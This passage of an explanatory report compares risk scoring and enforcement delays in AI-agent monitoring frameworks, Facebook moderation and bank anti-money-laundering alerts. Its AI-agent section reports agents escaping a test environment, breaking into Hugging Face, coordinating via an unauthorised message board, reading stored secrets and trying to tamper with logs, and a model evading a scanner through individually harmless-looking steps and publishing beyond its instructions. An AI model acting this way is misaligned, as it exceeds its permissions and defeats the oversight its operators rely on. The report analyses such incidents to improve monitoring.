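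When several policies apply, the system combines their scores:

combined score = 1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × …

If another policy gives the email 0.2, the combined score is 0.8. Ten policies that each give an action only 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so a company with many policies could block actions that none of them would block alone. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it counts the same evidence twice when two policies react to the same file.

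A more basic weakness of the confidential-data score is that it depends on what the agent has read, not on what it sends. After the agent has opened the contracts, an email to book a hotel room would also score 0.75. If agents routinely read confidential files, most of the flagged emails could be innocent. As written, the formula also ignores approval, so the consultant's email would still score 0.75 after a manager approved it.

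Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments. Two of them work for Kyvvu, whose software they use as an example. They say the software's scores indicate severity and are not calibrated probabilities. Calibration would require many records of agents' work with the real violations marked, and not enough of these exist yet.

When a violation involves more than one agent, the facts gathered from all agents matter. If one agent reads the contracts and a second emails the summary, neither agent's path contains both steps. MI9 keeps a separate state machine for each agent, so it would need another rule for messages between agents. Kaptein and colleagues' system can record that the first agent has confidential data and check that record before the second agent sends anything.

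### Grading violations instead of counting them

A path score estimates whether a proposed action would be a violation. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Compliance as a Trust Metric*, instead grade violations that have already happened. Their software first applies yes-or-no rules to a log, for example that anyone who reads a patient's record must be that patient's doctor. For each broken rule, it then measures the number of records affected, the time between the first and last violation, and the number of different kinds of data involved. It converts each measure M to a scale from 0 to 1:

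S = 1 − e^(−M/α)

A smaller α makes the score more sensitive to small violations. The software raises each of the three results to a power that sets its weight, then multiplies them together and by the importance of the rule. It adds the product to a running penalty, which fades over time like the decayed counters in card-fraud systems. The final score is 1 − tanh(penalty). The tanh function keeps the score between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect compliance.

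Wu and Konstantinidis compared this score with a yes-or-no verdict in four invented cases:

| Violation in a hospital | Graded score | Yes-or-no score |
|---|---|---|
| One record, on one day | 0.553 | 0 |
| 50 records over two days | 0.364 | 0 |
| A missed legal deadline for erasing data | 0.478 | 0 |
| One record, every day for 25 days | 0.420 | 0 |

The graded score ranks the cases, which the yes-or-no verdict can't do. But the first violation lowers the score by 0.447, which is most of the drop. In the case with 50 records, the score is only another 0.189 lower.

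The published formula also fails when an agent commits only one violation, however large. The time between the first and last violations is then zero, which makes the whole product zero, so an agent that sent 50,000 contracts in one email would keep a perfect score. The software presumably counts a single violation as lasting a day, since the first case in the table would otherwise have scored 1.

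Wu and Konstantinidis tested their software on synthetic hospital logs, not on AI agents. The software found every violation they had planted, but it processed only about 79 entries a second on the largest staff log, and they consider it suitable for periodic audits. A graded score could help a company decide which agent to investigate first or when to restore an agent's permissions, but it can't determine whether to let an agent send its next email.

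### A prototype that responds in 127 milliseconds

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes a prototype that acts on agents while they work. The prototype applies 25 fixed policies to the agents' telemetry, the record that software sends out about its own activity, and uses no learned risk score. In the test, five agents processed orders for an online shop, and Pathak and Jain deliberately misconfigured one to break a rule that EU customers' personal data must stay in the EU.

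In one example, an order agent gives an EU customer's data to a shipping agent, which passes it to an analytics agent in the United States. A check on the first handover alone finds no violation, because the data has not left the EU. A check on the second alone doesn't show where the data came from. The prototype stores the origin of the data and every handover, so it can apply the policy to the whole chain.

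The response to a violation ranges from an alert to quarantine, in which the agent loses access to its tools and the network, and it becomes more severe as the agent's recent violations add up. An agent with a burst of violations goes straight into quarantine before any human review, and only a human operator can release it.

Pathak and Jain report a median of 8.4 milliseconds to detect a violation and 127 milliseconds to act on it. The prototype prevented 98.3% of violations and interfered with 0.9% of legitimate operations. With an ordinary monitoring dashboard and no automatic action, detection took 15.2 seconds and the prevention rate was 27.1%.

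However, Pathak and Jain injected the violations themselves, putting 25 into each of ten runs of 500 operations. The violations were of four known types, including missing consent and unauthorised access. The detection times therefore measure how fast the prototype recognises violations its designers already had in mind, not how long an unforeseen violation would go undetected. Pathak and Jain also acknowledge that the prototype's performance against agents that adapt is unknown.

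The injected violations made up 5% of all operations. At the reported detection and false-positive rates, precision is 85%, but it would fall to about 10% if only 0.1% of operations were violations. Pathak and Jain estimate that 50 agents can produce more than 10,000 interactions an hour. At that volume, the prototype would wrongly interfere about 90 times an hour.

The reported figures are inconsistent. Pathak and Jain also give the false positive rate as 1.1% and, in another test with 5% violations, as 0.14%. They give the median delay as 127 milliseconds in one place, but elsewhere they report a median of 62 milliseconds for the same five agents and say that 99% of events were delayed by no more than 127 milliseconds. In a test with ten runs of 1,000 operations and a violation rate of 0.1%, they report preventing 99.92% of violations. That test would have included only ten violations,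 so the result could not have been between 90% and 100%.

It is also unclear what the prototype prevented. Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented if the system blocked it before the operation finished, but they start timing when the record of a step closes, and by then the step is normally over. The system may have stopped the later steps of a workflow, which would help if the violation depended on them, but an email to a consultant would already have been sent.

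A second test used 12,000 records from 48 hours of operation, without injected violations. Pathak and Jain report a prevention rate of 99.7% and say that the remaining 0.3% was about 37 violations. But 37 is 0.3% of all 12,000 records, so they seem to have divided the missed violations by the number of records rather than by the number of violations. Missing 37 violations would mean a prevention rate of about 94% if 5% of the records contained a violation, and about 69% if 1% did.

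### Nine days to identify the attackers

Real violations by AI agents in 2026 took far longer to detect. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Some of them escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI published a detailed timeline in an August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's monitoring and staff did |
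|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | A team noticed some of this activity around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal software store | An alert on 27 June led to a review, and staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store, which failed | After another alert, staff took the store offline |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No alert in the timeline |
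| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert in the timeline |
| 19 July | Gained further access to OpenAI's systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. OpenAI's next alert came more than eight days later and concerned activity inside OpenAI. Its staff discovered the link to Hugging Face only while investigating that alert. A system that processed every event in 8.4 milliseconds would have shortened this delay only if it had monitored the right events and had a rule or model that recognised them as a violation.

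The evidence was also divided between two companies. Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack before it disclosed the incident on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, but did not know which model was behind them. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the companies found they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

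The June incident was more a failure of response than of detection. The monitoring tool raised an alert within about a day of the agents taking control of the software store. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The store stayed online for another eight days. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

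An automatic stop on 27 June might have prevented much of what followed. But the alert was for a port sweep (a search for open connections on a network), and a test of hacking skills is likely to produce many port sweeps. Ending every test after such an alert could have made the tests useless. Reviewers needed more context than the alert provided to decide whether the agents were attacking their assigned targets or something else.

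Response time mattered again on 19 July. After the alert, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, each in its own test environment. This count covers 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, so it doesn't include the agents involved in June. A monitor that scored each agent separately would have had about 1,200 paths to examine, and the cooperation between agents would have been visible only in the messages.

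Greenblatt also reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, which could undermine any score based on those logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors used.

### Who reviews a flagged sequence

On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the attack, OpenAI also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about monitoring sequences of actions. It concerns an internal model designed to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI had stopped using for a time after several unwanted actions. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but it also published them on GitHub, a public site. In another, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions, and the model deliberately evaded it in steps that could each look acceptable.

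The second case undermines an assumption in the framework that Kaptein and colleagues published in March. They assumed that agents would not plan their paths to avoid monitoring, and called this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. A fixed score for each step is easier to evade if the agent tries to keep every step below the threshold.

OpenAI's new monitor reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the flag and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. The pause is automatic, but mild and easy to reverse. The user knows what the task was supposed to involve, so may spot a false alarm quickly. But the user also wants the task finished, and may be too willing to continue. OpenAI's post doesn't mention a second reviewer.

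To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The post doesn't give the number of cases, the recall or the false positive rate. The model doesn't always repeat the same actions in a replay, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

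By 20 July, the model had been back in limited use with this monitor for several weeks. OpenAI therefore already had the monitor when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but did not use it in the hacking tests. According to the technical report, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work, not on research tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what the agents had done, and the alert of 27 June shows that staff may not stop a test even when they get a warning.

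In June, the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page, but has not said how many harmless tests it expects this to interrupt.

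## Automatic removal of Facebook comments

Facebook's software deletes a comment as soon as its risk score is high enough, without waiting for staff to respond to an alert. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, measured how people behaved after such deletions. Cheng worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and the other two worked at EPFL, a Swiss university. They studied the system in the summer of 2022, and Meta has changed its enforcement a good deal since.

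### Comments on either side of a threshold

The system scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break Facebook's rule against violence and incitement. If the score exceeds a first threshold, Facebook hides the comment, and other people see it only if they change a setting to show all comments. If the score exceeds a second, higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment, leaving no sign of it for other users, and warns the author. Authors who have recently broken the rules also cannot post for 24 hours.

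The researchers compared only comments that scored close to a threshold. People who write threats differ from people who don't, so comparing everyone whose comments Facebook deleted with everyone else would be misleading. If the threshold were 0.90, a comment that scored 0.901 would be much like one that scored 0.899, but Facebook would normally delete only the first. If what happens next changes suddenly at the threshold, the deletion is probably the cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

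The threshold does not settle every case. Facebook deletes some lower-scoring comments after users report them, and other systems protect some higher-scoring ones. The researchers corrected for this with a ratio:

effect of a deletion = jump in later violations ÷ jump in the probability of deletion

Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of comments scoring just below the threshold and 70% of those just above it, and people whose comments score just above it later commit 0.06 fewer violations on average than those just below. Crossing the threshold raises the deletion rate by 50 percentage points, so the average effect of one deletion is 0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

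The data covered 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult US users wrote in English on 1.5 million posts between June and August 2022. For each thread, and separately for each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold and gave the most weight to the scores closest to the threshold. They also ran the same comparison on the period before that comment, when a deletion could not yet have had an effect, and found no significant differences.

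### What followed a deletion

In the table, a violation is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted. Short threads had at most 20 comments before the one in question. The figures in brackets are averages for threads or users just below the deletion threshold.

| After a deletion | Later violations | Later comments |
|---|---|---|
| Short threads, all users | −0.95 (from 1.5) | −13.2 (from 27.7) |
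| Short threads, without the author | −0.88 | −7.4 |
| Longer threads | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −0.12 (from 0.23) | −4.6 (from 13) |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | −0.19 | no clear effect |
| Repeat offenders, 7 days | −0.11 | no clear effect |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.28 | no clear effect |

These effects are large for the deletion of a single comment. First-time offenders committed about half as many violations in the following week. This was partly because they wrote about a third fewer comments, but violations per comment also fell by roughly a quarter. Over 28 days, they still had fewer violations, but the fall in comments was no longer distinguishable from zero. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules, but only briefly from commenting. The conclusion about commenting is less certain,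 because the 28-day estimate is also consistent with a loss of ten comments per person.

The effect on other people in short threads is harder to explain. They received no warning, and the comparison comments just below the deletion threshold were mostly hidden from them anyway. The researchers suggest that deletion stops a conversation from derailing. Another reason may be that some of the people whose comments were deleted could not post for a day, so the others could not argue with them.

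Hiding a comment had no significant effect on later violations or later comments, in threads or among authors. The evidence is fairly strong for short threads, because the sample was more than four times as large as the one for deletions and the margin of error excludes an effect close to that of deletion. Authors may not have noticed that their comments were hidden. Deletion came with a warning, much like the night-time email to hospital staff who had opened patients' records, and the study design can't separate the effect of the warning from that of removing the comment.

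Counting later violations also has the same weakness as the hospital trial, because the software that triggered the deletion helped count those violations. A commenter who learned to phrase threats so that they scored lower would appear to have improved.

### What the threshold comparison leaves out

The estimates apply only to comments near the thresholds. An explicit death threat would score far above both, and the data don't show whether deletion deters its author more or less than someone who wrote a borderline insult. The effects could also differ at other thresholds. For example, hiding might work better if Facebook applied it to worse comments.

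The results also don't show what happens to people whose comments Facebook deleted wrongly. The researchers did not view individual comments, so their averages combine correct and mistaken deletions in unknown proportions. Mistakes are probably common near a threshold, where the system's predictions are less certain than at higher scores. If someone stopped discussing politics after an undeserved warning, she would comment less and be less likely to be flagged again, and the researchers would count part of that change as success.

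The study also did not test whether the speed of deletion matters. The software deleted comments immediately, and there was no comparison group whose comments stayed up for an hour or a day while a person checked them.

### When a late removal is too late

Schneider and Rizoiu, in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, use a mathematical model from 2023 to estimate the cost of delay. In their model, a harmful post leads directly to n further harmful posts on average, each of which can lead to more. If n is 0.75, the expected total, including the first post, is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4. Now suppose a platform removes every harmful post after the same delay, by which time it has led to only m others. Then

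share of harmful posts avoided = (n − m) ÷ (1 − m)

The half-life of a post is the time it takes to produce half of its direct responses. If the platform removes each post at its half-life, m falls to 0.375 and the expected total of harmful posts falls by 60%, from 4 to 1.6. Schneider and Rizoiu cite average half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook and 20 hours on Instagram, so a moderator who needs two hours to remove a post would miss the average half-life on Facebook but not on Instagram.

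A delay therefore costs more when the audience arrives early. With n at 0.75, the model's formulas give the following results for removal after an hour and after a day:

| Half-life | Avoided after 1 hour | Avoided after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 56% | 42% |
| 105 minutes | 62% | 52% |
| 20 hours | 66% | 60% |

Late removal still helps in this model because responses decline slowly. Removal is most effective for posts that provoke many others, because it prevents a longer chain of responses. For two Twitter hashtags, Schneider and Rizoiu estimated that removal within 24 hours would avoid 29% of harmful posts about a supposed climate scam and 13% of those about putting America first. They calculated these figures from the speed of ordinary discussion on the two topics, without removing any posts to test them.

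Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated how illegal content spreads through a network of about 10,000 accounts. An average removal delay of nine hours or less cut the spread by at least 95%, but with an average delay of a day, users saw only about 60% less of the content. After 46 days, removal made almost no difference. They also estimated actual delays from 2024 records that platforms filed with the EU. The average time from posting to removal was about 31 days on Facebook and 87 on Instagram.

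Those records cover only content that the platforms classified as illegal, 8,613 items in Facebook's case, and more than 99% of the removals in the EU database have other grounds. A comment that Facebook deletes on its score alone does not stay up for a month, so the long delays come from content that the software did not catch. Platforms report that they usually act within 24 hours of a notice, so Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay occurs before anyone has flagged the content. Most of the delay is therefore detection latency, and responding faster to notices would barely reduce it.

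They recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases, and reduced visibility for doubtful ones until someone checks them. Facebook's hiding of comments could serve this purpose. Hiding had no measurable effect on commenters' behaviour, but it can still prevent most readers from seeing a threat while it is under review.

### Meta raises its thresholds

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's automatic filters would concentrate on illegal content and serious violations, and that Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. He also said the filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down, as Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* records. The stated reason was that the filters made too many mistakes and censored too much. Meta estimated that in December 2024, when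 it was removing millions of items a day, one or two in every ten removals may have been wrong.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then switched off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March, the number of mistakes in the United States had halved. By August, according to *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it had fallen by more than 75%.

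A company can halve its mistakes by halving its removals, even if its precision stays the same. If 15 of every 100 removals are mistakes, 50 removals will include only seven or eight. Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta relaxed its hate speech rules between those quarters, so some of the drop came from posts that it now allowed. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that the error figures look better partly because Meta is looking for fewer violations.

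Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is the better test. Meta began publishing it at the end of 2025, using a sample of removed items that reviewers had labelled. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives just over 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% by mid-2026. The share of wrong removals has therefore fallen from between 10% and 20% to a little under 10%, a much smaller improvement than 75%. The comparison is rough because the 75% is for the United States and the precision figures are global.

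Meta also gives the error rate as less than 0.1% of all content posted, which sounds far better because nearly all posts are harmless and stay up. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, a combined total of more than 570,000 a day.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), these figures combine removals by software and by human reviewers, so they don't give the error rate of automatic removal alone. They also don't measure recall. Meta does publish prevalence, an estimate of how common violating content is. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, it rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta variously attributes the increase to its work on reducing mistakes, more sharing of such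 content, changes in how reviewers label the samples, and real-world events. The threefold rise may therefore exaggerate the effect of the higher thresholds, but it doesn't support the idea that Meta reduced mistakes without leaving more violating content up.

Meta moved back toward automation in March 2026, when it announced that it would gradually shift much of the work of outside moderators to tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Meta said the new systems must first "consistently perform better" than current methods, Social Media Today reports.

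### Accounts closed by mistake

Wrongly closing an account does much more harm than wrongly deleting a comment, because the user can lose years of photographs or a business. In 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC, according to TechRound. Arise News reports that a man from Aberdeen lost his accounts on 4 June and that Meta rejected his appeal. Meta restored the accounts and apologised within hours of journalists raising his case on 3 July.

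BusinessGhana's *Instagram users complain of mass bans pointing finger at AI* reported that users blamed AI for the bans but had no direct evidence at the time. Meta admitted an error that affected Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem, and said that both AI and people enforce its rules. In one disputed case, which Slashdot relays from the BBC, a human moderator apparently double-checked the ban and upheld it.

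The complaints continued in 2026. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times, describes the case of Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband through accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for fraud and deception in March, rejected her appeal a week later, and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. If the hackers posted the material, the software may have flagged it correctly but penalized the wrong person.

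Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. The Next Web gives no test data to support the percentages, and the 13% reduction is hard to interpret without the staff's error rate. Meta's reply may mean that the new tools were not at fault, but it also confirms that automated systems issued those five bans.

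Accounts differ on who now hears appeals. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* reported in March that people would keep a large role in them. The Next Web says Meta planned to give AI more power over appeals as well, and later laid off staff who had handled them. Outside review seems to offer little help. FeedBagel's *Meta fails to respond to 98% of EU user ban appeals*, a summary of BBC reporting, says Meta almost never replies when Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that handles disputes with platforms, raises a banned user's case.

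The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how many bans are wrong, because users choose which decisions to contest. Companies have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed in the EU, according to Creatives Unite's *DSA*, but that figure covers all platforms and isn't limited to bans. Meta's own precision figures measure removed content, not closed accounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) notes that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has agreed to examine how the company disables accounts for the first time in the board's six years.

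## Money-laundering alerts that people review

Banks also use software to look for money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income. Facebook deletes a comment based on its score alone, but a bank's monitoring system normally sends an alert to an employee, who decides whether the bank should report the customer to the authorities. Many alerts come from fixed rules, which banks call scenarios, rather than learned scores. SAS, which sells such software, surveyed 850 specialists and reported that the use of AI and machine learning "remains modest" (*Anti-money laundering pros find expanding uses for AI. But adoption remains slow*).

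### From an alert to a report

Suppose a customer of an American bank earns a modest salary but receives 30 transfers from strangers over three days and sends nearly all the money abroad. The bank's software checks accounts overnight, and on 4 March 2026 a scenario for fast-moving funds raises an alert. The alert waits in a queue until 25 March, when an analyst compares the transfers with the customer's job and past activity. She could close the alert as unfounded, but she finds no link between the customer and the senders, so she passes it to an investigator. He looks for related accounts, asks the branch what it knows and writes a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank files the SAR on 22 April with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

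A bank must report suspicious transactions even without proof of a crime. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which concerns TD Bank, states that a bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character. An out-of-character transaction is reportable only if the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. A risk score can show that a transaction is unusual, but someone still has to look for an explanation. The bank may not tell the customer about a suspicious activity report, so an innocent customer has no chance to explain the transaction afterwards.

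The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, the period starts when the bank detects "facts that may constitute a basis for filing". An alert doesn't always contain such facts. In the example, the bank could argue that it detected them only when the analyst looked at the account on 25 March, which would make the deadline 24 April. A report filed 49 days after the alert would then be on time.

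If the software had scored every transfer within a second, the alert might have come a few days earlier, but it would have joined the same queue. The suspicious activity report doesn't stop payments either. The bank decides separately whether to close the account, restrict it or watch it more closely, and the customer can normally keep using it in the meantime.

### Project Hertha

Launderers often move money through accounts at several banks, and each bank sees only its own part of the chain. The operator of a payment system sees transfers between all the banks, but knows much less about each customer. *Project Hertha* tested whether a risk score from the operator would help banks find illicit accounts. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published it with the Bank of England in 2025.

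No real data set marks every laundering account in a country, so the project team generated a synthetic one. They trained AI models on anonymised bank records and used them to produce a year of activity for 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks, with 308 million transactions. They then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit.

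The team trained the models on the first nine months of data, which included seven types of scheme. They tested the models on the last three months, which also included three types that were not in the training data. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
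| Known types | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The extra score therefore helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts, an increase of five percentage points. The benefit was larger for new types of scheme and for schemes that spread across many accounts and banks. Banks did worse when they relied on the payment system's score instead of their own. The best method was to add that score to the bank's model as a feature, so that the model could learn from past investigations when the score was reliable.

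The models flagged about as many accounts as were illicit, so precision roughly equaled recall. Among 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of them illicit, banks alone would flag 440 correctly and 560 wrongly. With the extra score, they would flag 490 correctly and 510 wrongly, so about half of the investigations would still concern innocent people. When the payment system flagged only the riskiest 0.2% of accounts, 5% of its flags were wrong. When the threshold was low enough to find 51% of illicit accounts, 73% of its flags were wrong.

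Models that looked for unusual accounts without past examples found only 6% of the illicit ones, and between 92% and 95% of their flags were wrong. Scores that measure how unusual an employee is have the same problem on company networks.

Hertha's training data was also better than a real bank's. It labelled exactly which past accounts were illicit, while a bank has only a record of the customers it reported, which includes mistaken suspicions and omits launderers nobody noticed. The simulation contained no business accounts. It measured how many illicit accounts the models found but not how soon, so it gives no estimate of lead time. The BIS Innovation Hub itself calls the improvement "material, but small".

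### What TD Bank did not monitor

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and failing to maintain an adequate monitoring programme. It agreed to pay $3.1 billion in total, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* records that the bank's software did not check 92% of transactions by volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank had left out most cheques and all domestic transfers through the network Americans use for wages and bills. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, one with help from five employees.

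One fraud shows how long the gap could delay a report. From 2018 to 2023, the bank processed more than 3,000 transactions, worth over $300 million, for a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Nearly half of the transactions involved cheques. FinCEN says the bank began to report the activity only after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, and those reports covered only about 1% of the activity. The bank reported about 98% of the transactions in 2024, more than six years after the scheme began. A better risk score would not have flagged the cheques, because the software never received them.

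In another case the bank had the information but didn't use it. In 2020 an internal report listed a supposed clothing company among the bank's biggest cash customers, with $8 million to $20 million a quarter, and an analyst flagged it. The official in charge of compliance asked only to get the report quarterly instead of monthly. Prosecutors later charged a man linked to the company with taking part in an illegal money-transfer business.

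The $18.3 trillion is the value of all the transactions TD Bank didn't check, and nearly all of them were presumably innocent. FinCEN puts the suspicious transactions that the bank failed to report at about $1.5 billion. Nobody can say how much crime full monitoring would have stopped, but Adeyemo (2024), in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo at Press Conference*, described over $400 million in transactions that the bank handled for launderers working for sellers of fentanyl and other drugs. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

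### Alerts that nobody had read

TD Bank also fell behind on the alerts it did raise. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and it handled fewer than 60% within its own time limits. It left thousands uninvestigated for almost a year. In 2019 a senior manager responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes, for illustration, that an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert and has six productive hours a day. At that rate, one analyst reviews 18 alerts a day, and about 18 analysts would need a year to review 70,000. In 2016, the head of TD Bank's investigations unit reported a shortage of more than a dozen staff but recommended waiting to hire.

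As the investigators caught up, the delay moved to account closures. Requests to close accounts rose by 62.5% in early 2019, and until about that summer one employee reviewed all the requests for retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers the bank had already decided were too risky to keep received more than $5 billion while their accounts were still open. One was a brokerage firm with over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity. In October 2018, investigators asked for its accounts to be closed, but the bank didn't close them until the following July. The bank had reported the firm to FinCEN and still let it trade without restriction in the meantime.

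### How many alerts are unfounded

People in the industry often say that 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, but the evidence is thin. The BIS Innovation Hub says only that "reports have suggested" rates that high at many banks, citing a study of industry opinion. As in Hertha, the figure is the share of alerts that are false, not the share of innocent customers who are flagged.

Other figures vary widely. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a set of fixed rules had a recall of 78% and a precision of 18%, so 82% of its alerts were wrong. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system for finding money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts. Earlier rules had produced 211 alerts a month, of which 61% were worth pursuing. A new model produced 302 in its first month, and 89% were worth pursuing. Wrong alerts fell from about 82 to 33 a month,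 while correct ones roughly doubled.

Those are the developers' own results from a single month with three analysts. The analysts also read a language model's explanation of each alert, which listed the warning signs and supporting reasons. They said this helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. Reading the explanations may also have led them to confirm alerts they would otherwise have closed, in which case part of the improvement comes from the explanations and not from better detection.

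Analysts call an alert unfounded when they find too little to justify suspicion in the time available. The customer may still be guilty. Vendors usually base their claims about cutting "false positives" on these decisions, so the claims are only as reliable as the analysts' judgments.

### Disagreement and deference

A bank could measure how consistent its analysts are by having two of them review the same alerts separately, but published results of such tests are hard to find. The nearest evidence is a small exercise in *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), in which a junior and a senior anti-money-laundering practitioner and a language researcher rated 28 pieces of reasoning that language models had produced about suspicious transactions. The junior practitioner judged that the model had matched the evidence to the right pattern in 27 of them, the senior in 19 and the researcher in 15. Their agreement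 was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

The disagreement was partly because the researcher applied the instructions differently from the practitioners. The three were also rating a model's reasoning rather than deciding on live alerts. Still, the two practitioners differed on at least eight of the 28, a lot for people in the same profession with the same instructions.

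Analysts may also follow the software too readily. *Objectivaize measuring performance and biases in augmented business decision systems* describes an online experiment that IBM researchers ran with compliance alerts in mind. People made the right decision 72% of the time alone, the software was right 75% of the time, and people who saw its advice were right 76% of the time. When the advice was wrong, it made people's decisions 5% worse. They resisted wrong advice better when they could choose whether to see it.

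Deference may also depend on the content of the advice. According to a summary of *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants overrode an algorithm when the evidence contradicted it, but tended to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. If analysts do the same, their review would be weakest for customers whose names or nationalities already make them look suspicious. Warnings may help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people warned about AI errors were less likely to adopt the system's bias in experiments with medical decisions. None of these experiments tested bank analysts working through a long queue.

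### Closing alerts without a person

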